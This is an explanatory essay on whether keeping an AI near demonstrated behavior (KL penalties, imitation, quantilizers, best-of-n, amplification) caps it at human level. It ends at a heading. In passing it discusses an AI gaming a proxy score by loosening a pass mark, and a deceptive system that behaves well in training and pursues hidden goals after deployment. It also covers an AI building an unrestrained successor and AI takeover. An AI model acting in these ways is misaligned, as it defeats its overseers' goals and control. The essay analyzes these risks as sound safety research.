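# Does keeping an AI close to demonstrated behavior cap it at the demonstrator's level?

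## Staying close to demonstrated behavior, and the argument that this is a cap

Distributional conservatism is an approach to AI safety in which designers build an agent to stay near familiar situations and near behavior already shown by a trusted demonstrator, which may be a person, a group, or an existing system. Some designs copy the demonstrator outright, while others let the agent depart a little to get a better result but penalize it for the distance. Critics of both designs argue that an agent that does only what its demonstrators would do can do no better than they do, so less cautious systems will surpass it.

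Suppose a biology laboratory hands its daily running to an AI. The laboratory has years of records of its staff ordering reagents, growing cells, repeating failed tests and deciding when to abandon a line of work. A conservative AI would run the place as the staff would. It would not culture a pathogen that nobody there has handled, or rewire the incubators, even if it calculated that doing so would raise the month's output. This restraint makes the design attractive, but it could also rule out the laboratory's next great discovery if that depends on doing something nobody there has done.

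### The basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Part of the staff's policy, for example, might be to repeat a failed test with fresh reagents nine times in ten and change the protocol one time in ten. Designers measure how far an agent departs from a set of probabilities called the *reference distribution*. Ideally this would be the staff's own policy, but designers can't observe that directly, so they usually substitute a model of the staff fitted to the records.

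*Imitation learning* yields such a model by training a system to predict a demonstrator's actions, after which the system can also reproduce them. Language models start this way. Developers train them to predict the next word of text, most of it written by people, and a model with only this training is called a *base model*. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that earned a high score more likely. Because a computer has to be able to calculate the score, it is normally a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. For example, the laboratory's owners want true findings, but they could use the number of tests that pass quality control as the score because their computer can count those.

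*Coverage* is the extent to which the demonstrations include, with non-negligible probability, the situations and actions that a better policy would need. The staff change the protocol after one in ten failed tests, so their records cover that response if it turns out to be the best one. Even many years of records would not cover a best response that needs an instrument no one has ever switched on.

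Researchers commonly measure departure from the reference by the *KL divergence*, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. For an agent's policy $\pi$ and a reference $\beta$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

In the failed-test example, an agent that repeats the test half the time and changes the protocol half the time has a KL divergence from the staff of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that if an observer is unsure whether the agent or the reference produced some actions, and the agent did, the KL divergence is how much evidence for the agent the observer should expect to collect.

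The measure is large when the AI often takes an action that the reference almost never takes. If the staff changed the protocol only once in a thousand failures, the same even split would measure 2.76 nats. If they never changed it, the value would be infinite. The values also add up over a run. A hundred decisions at 0.51 nats each total 51 nats, so Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to watch the total over a whole run rather than the figure per step.

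In training, designers can limit the divergence to a fixed number of nats, or they can subtract from the score a *KL penalty* proportional to the divergence. Cohen and colleagues described the penalty in 2024 as standard in the leading language models, with the base model as the reference.

### Why anyone wants the restriction

Part of the case for staying close to demonstrated behavior is that actions people commonly take are rarely catastrophic, even when nobody can say why a given action is safe. Whatever the staff do every week has had many chances to go badly wrong, and mostly it hasn't.

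The rest of the case concerns the score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a long argument against building goal-seeking AI, describes two correlated objectives, the one people care about and a practical approximation to it. Optimizing the approximation improves both at first, but past some point the real objective gets worse while the approximation keeps rising. The paper's example is an admittedly apocryphal nail factory that made masses of tiny, useless nails when given a quota by number, and huge, useless ones when given a quota by weight. In the laboratory, more passed tests probably does mean more careful work across the things staff ordinarily do, but the highest-scoring action available to an AI may be to loosen the pass mark. An imperfect score is most misleading on unusual actions, because nobody considered them when choosing the score, and a strong optimizer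 searches for high scores everywhere, including among those actions.

Staying close to the reference keeps the agent out of that territory most of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, illustrates this with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good apple without inspecting any, but can't be nearly so sure of that when searching the heap for the most extreme apple.

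But this protection holds only if the distribution is in fact safe and the task does not require filtering it very hard, according to one participant in the discussion of Adam Jermyn's forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. Cohen and colleagues say that bad outcomes which are unlikely under the reference remain very unlikely under a KL constraint, which is true only if the KL budget is very small. If a disastrous act has a probability of one in a million under the reference, a budget of 0.01 nats lets an agent raise that to about one in 640, and a budget of one nat lets the agent raise it to nearly one in ten. Only an act with a probability of exactly zero under the reference stays at zero whatever the budget.

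A model of the staff can also differ from the staff themselves. Suppose the staff would never do a certain thing, but the model gives it a one percent chance because it was trained on limited data. An agent that copies the model perfectly has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from the staff. Cohen and colleagues prove the general result, which means that staying close to a reference learned by imitation does not guarantee staying close to the demonstrator.

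### The cap argument

Critics seldom write the objection out in full. Laid out step by step, it runs as follows.

1. The agent does only what is likely under the reference distribution.
2. Superhuman results need acts that are unlikely under that distribution.
3. So the agent cannot produce superhuman results.
4. Rival agents without the restriction can produce them.
5. The rivals will therefore displace the restricted agent, and its safety will protect nobody.

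Premise 1 is an idealization, and how well it holds depends on the method. A tight budget for deviating from demonstrated behavior nearly enforces it. Under a penalty, an agent can still do things the demonstrator would be unlikely to do if the reward is high enough, which weakens both the cap and the safety case. When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with a constant penalty per token (a word or a piece of one), the agent would find a strategy with a reward high enough that the penalty stopped mattering. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned to earn much reward. They ended up building a fixed budget into the policy.

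The argument depends mostly on premise 2. The sharpest version of that premise comes from a debate about quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of the reference distribution. The *Quantilization* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this literature first appeared, describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In May 2023, Alex Altair asked on the forum why such an agent should not also discard the very highest-scoring actions. One commenter agreed that this would work for stacking blocks, but raised the cases of curing cancer and supervising the training of a superhuman AI. There the designer wants the AI to do something unlikely, and can't ask for that while restricting it to what is likely.

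A year later, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) made a related claim about training data. It predicted that models trained passively on human data would soon stop improving through scale alone and would fall short of superhuman intelligence. The paper acknowledges that a sufficient dataset is possible in principle, since any superhuman AI would have learned from some body of data, but it expresses doubt that a fixed stock of human records would be sufficient. That depends on how much of what a system needs to learn is covered by the records, which varies from task to task.

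Premise 2 also needs a more precise sense of "unlikely". For it to hold, all the sequences of choices that lead to the superhuman achievement must *together* have negligible probability under the reference. The low probability of one exact sequence isn't enough, because ordinary work has that too. If a project involves a hundred decisions, each with two options that the staff choose equally often, any particular sequence has a probability of about one in 10<sup>30</sup>, yet the staff produce one such sequence every time they finish a project. The premise is plausible for a cure that depends on a technique no one has tried, but much less obvious for one that depends on forty known techniques in the right order. The forum reply itself grants that a long chain of moderately unusual steps can lead somewhere new, and adds that the simple safety guarantee then no longer holds.

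Step 3 has support from people who favor the restriction. Cohen and colleagues write that closeness to a base policy "limits the upside of RL [reinforcement learning], since it forgoes optimal policies". They concede that they have no roadmap to "A+ performance", but say they do have one to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". Critics can fairly quote the first half of that concession, but the second half contradicts step 3. The cap argument needs a ceiling at the demonstrators' level, which is a much stronger claim than a ceiling somewhere below the optimum. An agent can fall short of the best possible policy and still perform well above every person it learned from.

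Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a less favorable assessment. It says that quantilizers and similar designs would incur "a significant performance cost" because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, and that they are unlikely to be worth it. This forecast deserves some weight because it comes from people who build such systems, but it is not a measurement. The same part of the report notes that most of these methods remain untested in frontier systems and calls for experiments to measure how much they reduce performance.

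Premises 4 and 5 are about markets and states as much as about machines. A gap in ability leads to displacement only if it affects work that buyers pay for or governments fight over, and only if the bolder system does not ruin its owner first.

### Which level?

The discussion so far has relied on the phrase "the demonstrator's level", which has at least three meanings. An example with invented figures will help distinguish them. In this example, three members of the laboratory's staff each carry out projects with three stages, and a project succeeds only if all three stages succeed.

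| | Growing the cells | Running the test | Analyzing the data | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 60% | 50% | 27% |
| Ben | 50% | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Chen | 60% | 60% | 90% | 32% |

The average demonstrator succeeds 29 percent of the time, and the best, Chen, succeeds 32 percent of the time. The best policy that the demonstrations cover is to grow the cells as Ana does, run the test as Ben does and analyze the data as Chen does. It succeeds 73 percent of the time, provided Ben's way of testing works on cells grown in Ana's way. Nobody in the building has performed at that level, though the records contain every action it requires. A real agent might still fail to find that policy, or to stay close to the reference while following it.

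The choice of reference also changes these levels. A very good model of Ana alone, on one morning, would put nearly all its probability on the one thing she is about to do, so an agent held close to it would have almost no room to choose. A model of the whole staff over ten years would spread its probability over far more actions. *Embedded Agency* asks where "trusted" distributions would come from, and part of the difficulty is that a broader distribution leaves more room for both good and bad policies.

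Published claims about the cap differ in whose level they use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* rejects the hope that an AI which imitates people will be no more capable than people, in part because developers train these systems on almost all written text rather than on any single human's output. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), study a cautious agent that can hand decisions to a human mentor. They prove that it comes to do at least about as well as the mentor, which sets a lower limit on its performance but no upper limit. They also argue, informally by their own description, that it would significantly outperform "some mentors", which could mean mediocre mentors rather than the best available.

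Each of these levels can be measured by the quality of a single act or by the total output of many acts. An agent that runs each test exactly as well as the average technician, but runs fifty in the time a technician needs for one, matches the technician in quality and has fifty times the output. Premise 2 is mostly about the quality of individual acts, such as the brilliant step that no demonstrator would take. Premise 5 is at least as much about output, because a rival laboratory can win by producing more findings as well as by producing better ones. Whether staying close to demonstrated behavior caps an agent depends on which level a critic means, and the argument works only if the critic means the same one in every premise.

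## Faithful copies: what one imitator can do, and what many fast ones can do

The strictest way to keep an AI close to a demonstrator is to have it copy the demonstrator exactly. Suppose a copy of Ana, one of the laboratory's three staff, takes every action with the same probability as Ana in every situation. The laboratory responds to the copy as it would to her, so any given course of events in a project is equally likely with either of them. Ana completes 27 percent of her projects, so the copy will too, and it will match her on any other measure of the work. The cap argument is therefore right about the quality of a perfect copy's work on a single project.

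Real copies can do worse than the demonstrator, partly because people act on information the machine lacks. Say half the cell cultures are contaminated, and Ana throws out exactly those because she can smell the contamination. An AI with no sense of smell can learn from the records only that she throws out half. If it matches her probabilities as well as its sensors allow, it will throw out half the cultures at random and be wrong half the time.

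### Small errors on long tasks

Small copying errors can also grow. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes a copy that makes the wrong choice with a small probability ε in the situations its demonstrator normally meets. A wrong choice can carry the copy somewhere the demonstrator never went, where the records offer no guidance and it may keep making mistakes. If a task has T steps and the copy loses one point for each bad step, the expected number of extra points lost can grow in proportion to εT².

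Take a copy of Ana that errs once in a thousand steps and wastes every step from its first error onward. By step t it has erred with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>t</sup>, so over the whole task it expects to waste

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right)$$

steps. That comes to 0.055 steps on a task of ten steps and 4.9 on a task of a hundred. The task is ten times as long and the loss is 89 times as large. A copy that could recover immediately from each error would waste only 0.1 steps out of the hundred.

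This is a worst case, and many laboratory mistakes are easy to correct. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell also published a partial remedy in 2011. The copy runs, the demonstrator says what she would do in the situations it reaches, and the copy is retrained on her answers. Where mistakes are recoverable, the loss then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. But this takes up the demonstrator's time, and the copy has to be allowed to get into bad situations first.

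### When the machine cannot do what the person does

Paul Christiano describes a problem with imitation in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital. A person is showing a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot can either stack the blocks in ten seconds or knock the pile over in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. By most natural measures, the robot's best imitation of the person is to fail every time, because its failures look more like the person's than its slow successes do.

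This result follows from the KL divergence. A robot that always fails is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, from the person. A robot that sometimes stacks the blocks slowly is infinitely far from the person, who never does that. So a robot that stays as close as it can to the demonstrations scores zero, while the person scores 95 percent. The robot would have to depart from the demonstrations even to match that score.

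Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the work on cautious agents and mentors, disagreed. He replied that a good enough predictor will learn to do everything the person does that it is able to learn, and that wanting it to solve the task some other way is wanting a different kind of safe AI. His reply is strongest for work done at a keyboard, where the person and the machine can take the same actions. Christiano suggests having the person operate the machine by remote control, so that both produce outputs in the same format. But that doesn't help if the machine can't reproduce the reasoning behind the keystrokes.

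In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes to fix this problem by having the person adapt to the machine. He describes a game with three players. Hugh, a person, must always complete the task while trying to pass for the AI. Arthur, the AI, tries to pass for Hugh. Eva, another AI, guesses which of them produced each result. In the blocks example, Eva would soon notice that only Hugh finishes in three seconds. Hugh would then slow down to ten seconds, so the demonstrations would include something Arthur can copy.

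Only Hugh is trying to achieve anything beyond the game, so Christiano thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely. But Arthur learns only what he and Hugh can both do in ways Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the system can't learn to move at all. Christiano accepts that the system may be significantly weaker than either of them, and Cohen thought it looked more like the worst of both worlds than the best.

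### Copying someone who keeps learning

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitators also can't copy a person who keeps learning for months. A person's brain keeps changing as she works, but a language model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and these stay fixed in ordinary use. Anything new has to reach the model through its *context window*, the text it can take in at one time.

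Byrnes imagines a system like a language model that learns to predict the moves of another program while that program learns the Atari game Breakout. The program starts out playing at random and becomes good over a million rounds of practice. If the imitator's weights are then frozen and it plays on its own, it may well reproduce the skill it saw. But Byrnes says it would not keep improving for another ten million moves, as the original would, and arrive at strategies it never saw. The original improves because a learning rule keeps changing its weights. The imitator would have to simulate millions of those changes using only the temporary values it computes as it reads. Byrnes grants that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible program, including the learner itself.

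Byrnes's example for people is a man called Joe. Byrnes thinks language models are good at imitating Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But he thinks they can't imitate Joe's learning well enough to reproduce what he would do over years of building a field absent from the training data. If Byrnes is right, a copy can start level with its demonstrator and fall further behind every month. After a year, the laboratory's copy of Ana would still be only as good as Ana was in January, while the real Ana would have improved.

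Byrnes's main thought experiment is about a model whose training data contains no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, but which has several textbooks on the subject in its context window. He strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions whose answers aren't in the books, or take the subject further, though nobody has run the experiment. The concepts build on one another; nobody can understand eigenvectors, for example, without first understanding matrix multiplication. But each time the model produces a token, it has only a fixed number of layers of computation in which to make sense of everything in its context.

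The most developed reply is that a model can write notes. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation suited to its own needs. Later steps can build on that explanation, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of a chain of reasoning. Byrnes answers that the notes are just another textbook, and if no textbook can get the idea across within one pass through the network, the model's own notes can't either. In his view, a student's notes help her because her brain changed while she was writing them. If she sent them back in time, her younger self would still need weeks of study. He says the same about longer context windows, and adds that no amount of text would turn GPT-2, a model from 2019, into GPT-5.

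Byrnes's opponent conceded that current models would fail at linear algebra, but suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations fitted to its own early layers, and to try another when one doesn't help. He also doubted that automating AI research would require ideas as new as linear algebra once was. Another commenter built a small network that imitated 50 steps of a standard method for finding the best-paying of several slot machines, and reported that it kept learning successfully up to step 100. This counts against any blanket claim that imitators can't learn past their demonstrations. But learning which machine pays best mostly requires keeping a tally, while Byrnes's claim is about forming new concepts.

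Designers could let the weights change during use, and Byrnes expects that somebody will eventually find a good way to do so, but he argues that the system would then no longer be only an imitator. In his example, an AI learns Pac-Man from people who are all kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps training on the game's score, it will soon stop being kind to them. One critic hopes instead for better imitation methods that copy how people learn as well as what they do. The safety argument would then still hold, but nobody has shown such a method working over months of human learning.

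### What the mathematics of autumn 2026 adds

Byrnes supported his view by observing that language models are very good at using concepts from their training data, but that mathematicians had not seen them invent useful new ones. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay from before the autumn results, likewise says that AI is very good at searching and recombining ideas but has not yet produced a substantial new conceptual framework.

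In October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians had long expected that any proof would need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), this one needed none. Alexander Dunn, who helped pioneer some of the techniques it uses, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

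This result does not refute Byrnes's observation, but it makes premise 2 of the cap argument look weaker. All the main ingredients were in the literature, yet experts had believed that the literature could not yield the result. Known techniques, applied in the right order, produced something no person had managed.

The full Riemann hypothesis was proved on November 20. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, describes how Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's model Claude, released 17 million lines of computer-checked proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so it is too early to say whether the proof contains a new concept. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he steered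 the search toward a setting where two ideas might work together and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the process. That sounds like recombination directed by a person, though a proof of that size could contain much that he didn't describe.

These results are an imperfect test of Byrnes's argument. Developers train leading models by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so these models' successes don't show that a pure imitator could do the same. Proving a theorem is also different from building a field over years. A better test would be whether a model with frozen weights can develop a theory over several months and then use it to develop the next one.

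### A thousand copies at fifty times the speed

Designers can run many copies of an imitator even if it never improves on its demonstrator. Cohen asked on a forum whether enough fast imitations of people could keep the world safe from more dangerous AI. He imagined a group of well-meaning people in a house with a computer, typing responses to whatever appears on the screen. A system would learn to predict what they type. Designers would then freeze it and run many copies at high speed on jobs such as writing code, watching for dangerous projects and managing other copies.

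Suppose the laboratory runs 1,000 copies of Ana, each doing 50 times as much in a week as she does. Together they do 50,000 years of Ana's work in a year, none of it better than hers. How much this speeds up a project depends on the project. Imagine one that would take Ana 100 weeks:

| Part of the project | Ana alone | 1,000 fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Reading papers and analyzing separate data sets | 60 weeks | 12 minutes |
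| Reasoning in which each step needs the one before | 30 weeks | 4.2 days |
| Waiting for cells to grow | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Whole project | 100 weeks | 10.6 weeks |

The copies finish about nine times as fast as Ana, far short of 50,000 times. Their number helps only with the reading and analysis. Their speed helps with the reasoning, but neither speeds up the cells. With more incubators, the laboratory could run hundreds of these projects side by side, though each would still take more than ten weeks. Many copies can share the work of screening a library of chemicals or checking ten thousand papers for a particular error, but they can't easily divide a long argument that one mind has to work through as a whole.

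Byrnes's argument adds a harder limit. If one copy can't form a deep new concept, it is hard to see how a thousand could, just as a thousand first-year students together don't have a professor's understanding. He imagines that a datacenter full of human geniuses, sealed for the equivalent of a century, would produce entirely new sciences, but he doesn't expect this of language models. He accepts that future models might match what the geniuses could do in one minute, because people can't learn much in a minute either. So large numbers of copies should do best on work that can be split into pieces short enough that none requires learning anything deep.

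That may describe more work than it seems to. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reports that 10,000 autonomous agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. It is unclear from the result how much of the success came from the number of agents. The mathematician Terence Tao expects more work of this kind. Willison (2026) passes on a description of what Tao calls "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines divide up complex problems and people do the creative parts.

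Running many fast copies also changes the safety case. Suppose Ana is careful enough to cause a serious accident only once in 10,000 years of work, so nobody would worry about employing her. 1,000 perfect copies working at 50 times her speed would cause about five serious accidents a year, even though the KL divergence between each copy and Ana is zero. Staying close to a demonstrator controls the accident rate per action, so the number of accidents grows in proportion to the number of actions unless there is some other protection.

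Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, pressed Cohen hardest on how hard accurate imitation would be. An imitation as safe as a person has to capture that person's values, along with many quirks irrelevant to the job. An agent that pursues a goal needs to model people only as closely as the goal requires, so Dai expected the dangerous agent to arrive first. Cohen replied that an agent trying to take over the world would need an excellent model of how people think strategically and a model of the rest of the world, whereas the imitator only has to model one household. He also thought that small errors in copying someone's values would do little harm.

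Dai also found a problem with speed. Real people can't keep up with a copy running 50 times as fast, so they can't go through everything it experiences and show it how they would respond. In the version of the scheme that Cohen and Dai discussed, people step in now and then after reading the recent history, so the system would learn to act like someone who has no memory of the project apart from the notes. Cohen agreed with this but thought such a person could still do competent work.

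Language models have since partly supported each of them. Predicting human text turned out to be an early route to broad ability, which favors Cohen. But the models were rough imitations of people in general, far less accurate than the copies his plan needs, and developers went on to train them by reinforcement learning without waiting for better copies.

### Copying a person who has AI help

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano accepts that a standard form of imitation will never outperform its expert. But he points out that the expert can use AI systems while giving the demonstrations, so the demonstrated performance can far exceed what people can do unaided. Repeating this process is known as *amplification*.

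In the laboratory, designers could first train an assistant to do what Ana does in an hour. They would then give Ana a larger task and ten copies of that assistant. She would split the task among them and assemble the results, and the designers would train a new assistant to imitate the whole team. The new assistant would do in one go what takes Ana about 11 hours. If Ana then got ten copies of the new assistant and the designers trained again, the next assistant would do 111 hours' worth of her work, and one more round would bring that to 1,111.

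Errors build up through the rounds too. If each hour of work is right 99 percent of the time, and the final result needs all 111 hours to be right, it will be right only 33 percent of the time unless somebody catches the mistakes. Cohen also noticed that if the real person always acts as the manager, the system never gets fresh demonstrations of the small jobs, such as making a good spreadsheet for the manager to read.

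Amplification exceeds the unaided person's level without any assistant straying from its own demonstrations, because the demonstrator becomes the person working with the previous assistant. After three rounds the assistant may be close to "Ana with ten assistants" and very far from Ana alone, who might never produce such an answer in a single sitting. The original assurance that the AI does only what Ana would do becomes an assurance that it does only what she would do *with help from the previous assistant*, which is less reassuring if she can't tell when that assistant is wrong. Amplification also works only on tasks that Ana can break into pieces. Christiano suspects that the approach could make full use of whatever abilities AI systems have, but he calls that a big open question.

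### Predicting a person and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made a different case in 2023 against the idea that imitation stops at human level. He argued that predicting people can take more ability than being one of them. A person can write down a product followed by its two large prime factors just by multiplying the primes. A system that has to predict the primes from the product must factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, a scientist writes up her results after running the experiment, but a system predicting her paper has to work out the results from her description of the method. So training on human text doesn't stop a model from learning more than the people who wrote it.

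This is correct about the task, but how much we can infer from it about any actual model is less clear. One reply described a game of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in code. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but winning a third of the time takes no skill. Similarly, a model can predict text well enough to be useful without predicting the hardest parts.

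A model that imitates faithfully won't show any ability it has beyond the demonstrator's. For example, if a predictor that understood chess better than any grandmaster were asked to continue a grandmaster's game, it would make the grandmaster's mistakes about as often as the grandmaster does. To get better chess from it, designers would have to ask for something other than accurate imitation.

Hidden ability also bears on safety, because several arguments that imitators are dangerous assume that the predictor contains a powerful reasoner. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six such arguments and reject all of them. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible and easily detected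 imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should not make such an error.

The objection Cohen and Hutter discuss at greatest length is about deception. Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training might produce a system with goals of its own, which behaves well during training so that those goals aren't changed, and pursues them afterward. Applied to an imitator, this would mean that part of the network is an agent that allows accurate imitation until the designers deploy the system. Cohen and Hutter reply that such an agent would exist only because it helped with prediction, so it would have no need to think about a world beyond the current calculation. They add that its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. That job doesn't require an agent, so they argue that training should gradually replace it with something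 simpler. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, and that it gets more complicated when the agent and the imitating part share the same weights.

Their conclusion seems reasonable for a single copy of a single person. It is harder to extend to a thousand fast copies working together, which would resemble a state more than a person. Cohen's earlier plan relied on such a population being powerful enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Dai asked him whether some of the copies, once they were managing others, might develop ambitions to reshape the world according to their own ideals. Cohen answered that if the demonstrators were well-adjusted people, he didn't expect everyone to end up dead, however strange things became for the copies. His answer offers some reassurance about extinction, but much less about ordinary abuses of power, which well-adjusted people have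 often committed.

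## Choosing the best of what demonstrators might do

A faithful copy of Ana produces both good and bad plans, as she does. Designers can get better results without teaching the copy anything new by asking it for several plans and carrying out the best one. Every plan is still one that Ana might have produced.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It works in four steps.

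1. Take a reference distribution over plans, such as a model of what the staff might do.
2. Score every plan with a proxy reward, such as the number of tests that pass.
3. Starting from the highest score, keep plans until their combined probability under the reference reaches a chosen fraction q.
4. Pick one of the kept plans at random, in proportion to its probability under the reference.

With q = 1, the agent only imitates the reference. As q shrinks toward zero, it comes to choose the highest-scoring plan that the reference ever produces.

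The safety guarantee follows from the last two steps. The kept plans had a combined probability of q and now have a combined probability of 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. A plan that straddles the cutoff gets less than this, and a discarded plan gets nothing. Writing β for the reference and π for the quantilizer, π(a) ≤ β(a)/q for every plan a. If h(a) is the harm that plan a would do, and is never negative, then

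$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \beta(a)\,h(a).$$

Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q. Designers don't need to know which plans are harmful, and this limit holds for any score, however bad.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm. If no plan may become more than 1/q times as likely as it is for the demonstrators, a strategy gets the highest average score by making the top-scoring plans exactly 1/q times as likely and never choosing the rest, as a quantilizer does.

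Suppose the quality of the staff's plans follows a normal distribution and the score measures quality perfectly. The table shows the average quality of the chosen plan, in standard deviations above the staff's mean, and the highest probability that selection could give a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average quality | KL divergence | Catastrophe, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
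| 0.1 | 1.75 | 2.3 nats | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 4.6 nats | 1 in 10,000 |
| one in a billion | 6.2 | 20.7 nats | no limit |

The bound in the last row is 1,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. In general the bound is c/q, where c is the chance of catastrophe under the reference, so it is useful only when q is much larger than c. Selection therefore has a useful guarantee only for tasks where good enough plans are much more common than catastrophic ones.

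The bound is much tighter than the one a limit on KL divergence provides. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth diverges from its reference by 2.3 nats and raises the probability of the one-in-a-million catastrophe to at most one in 100,000. An agent constrained only to stay within 2.3 nats of the reference could raise it to about one in five.

MIRI's example is an AI that is supposed to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by causing more deaths from another disease. If people would hardly ever propose this, a quantilizer will hardly ever do it, even if the plan scores very well. The same is true of building a second AI that pursues the score without restraint. An agent that only needs a good enough score might build one, because that is an effective way to get the score. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do either as the people in its reference.

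### What improvement costs

A quantilizer needs the whole reference distribution, and nobody can list everything a language model might write. Practitioners use a simpler rule called *best-of-n*, in which they draw n candidates from the reference, score them and return the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n can return a plan only if that plan is among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times the plan's probability under the reference. So best-of-10 has the same factor-of-ten limit as a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth. Its average score is slightly lower, at 1.54 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.75.

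Its KL divergence is easy to work out if no two candidates tie. Let u be the fraction of the reference distribution that scores below the winner. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its probability density is nu<sup>n−1</sup>, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to 1.4 nats for ten candidates and 5.9 nats for a thousand. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves under more general assumptions that the divergence never exceeds this.

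The divergence can be much smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes a constructed example where the best answer has a probability of one in 100,000. As the number of candidates grows, the divergence rises when a better answer becomes likely to appear among them and levels off in between. Once the best answer appears almost every time, the divergence settles at ln(100,000), or 11.5 nats, and more candidates don't change it, because selection can't find answers that the reference doesn't cover.

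There is also a limit on how much improvement any method can get from a given departure. If quality under the reference is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most σ√(2·KL). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof. Let R be quality measured from the reference's mean. A standard inequality says that for any positive number t,

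$$t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta)+\ln \mathbb{E}_\beta\!\left[e^{tR}\right].$$

For a normal distribution, the last term equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives a gain of at most KL/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL). For the top tenth, this limit is 2.15 standard deviations, so the quantilizer's gain of 1.75 is most of what is possible at that divergence. Mroueh proves the same kind of limit for any reward whose tails are no fatter than a normal distribution's, and no algorithm can exceed it.

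Returns diminish steeply because the maximum gain grows with the square root of the divergence, so doubling it takes four times the divergence. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so quadrupling it means raising that number to roughly its fourth power, for example from ten to ten thousand.

Selection therefore needs only a few candidates to beat the average demonstrator, but further gains take many more. Suppose the scores of the staff's plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 points out of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, and Chen's plans average 65. The best of ten plans drawn from the whole staff would average 67.7, which beats Chen's typical plan. Keeping only the top hundredth of plans would raise the average to 73.3, and keeping only the top billionth would raise it to 90.8. Reaching 90.8 would take at least a billion candidates for every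 decision, and the figure assumes that the bell curve holds six standard deviations above the mean, where nobody has data.

The value of research ideas may be spread much less evenly. Suppose one plan in a thousand leads to a discovery worth 1,000 ordinary plans, so that the average plan is worth about two ordinary ones. A set of 1,000 candidates has a 63 percent chance of including at least one such plan, so the best of the set is worth about 630 ordinary plans on average. Mroueh notes that fatter tails raise the limit, and that in some cases the gain can grow in direct proportion to the divergence. The cap is therefore weakest where demonstrators occasionally do something brilliant, provided it also gets a high score.

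### A hundred decisions in a row

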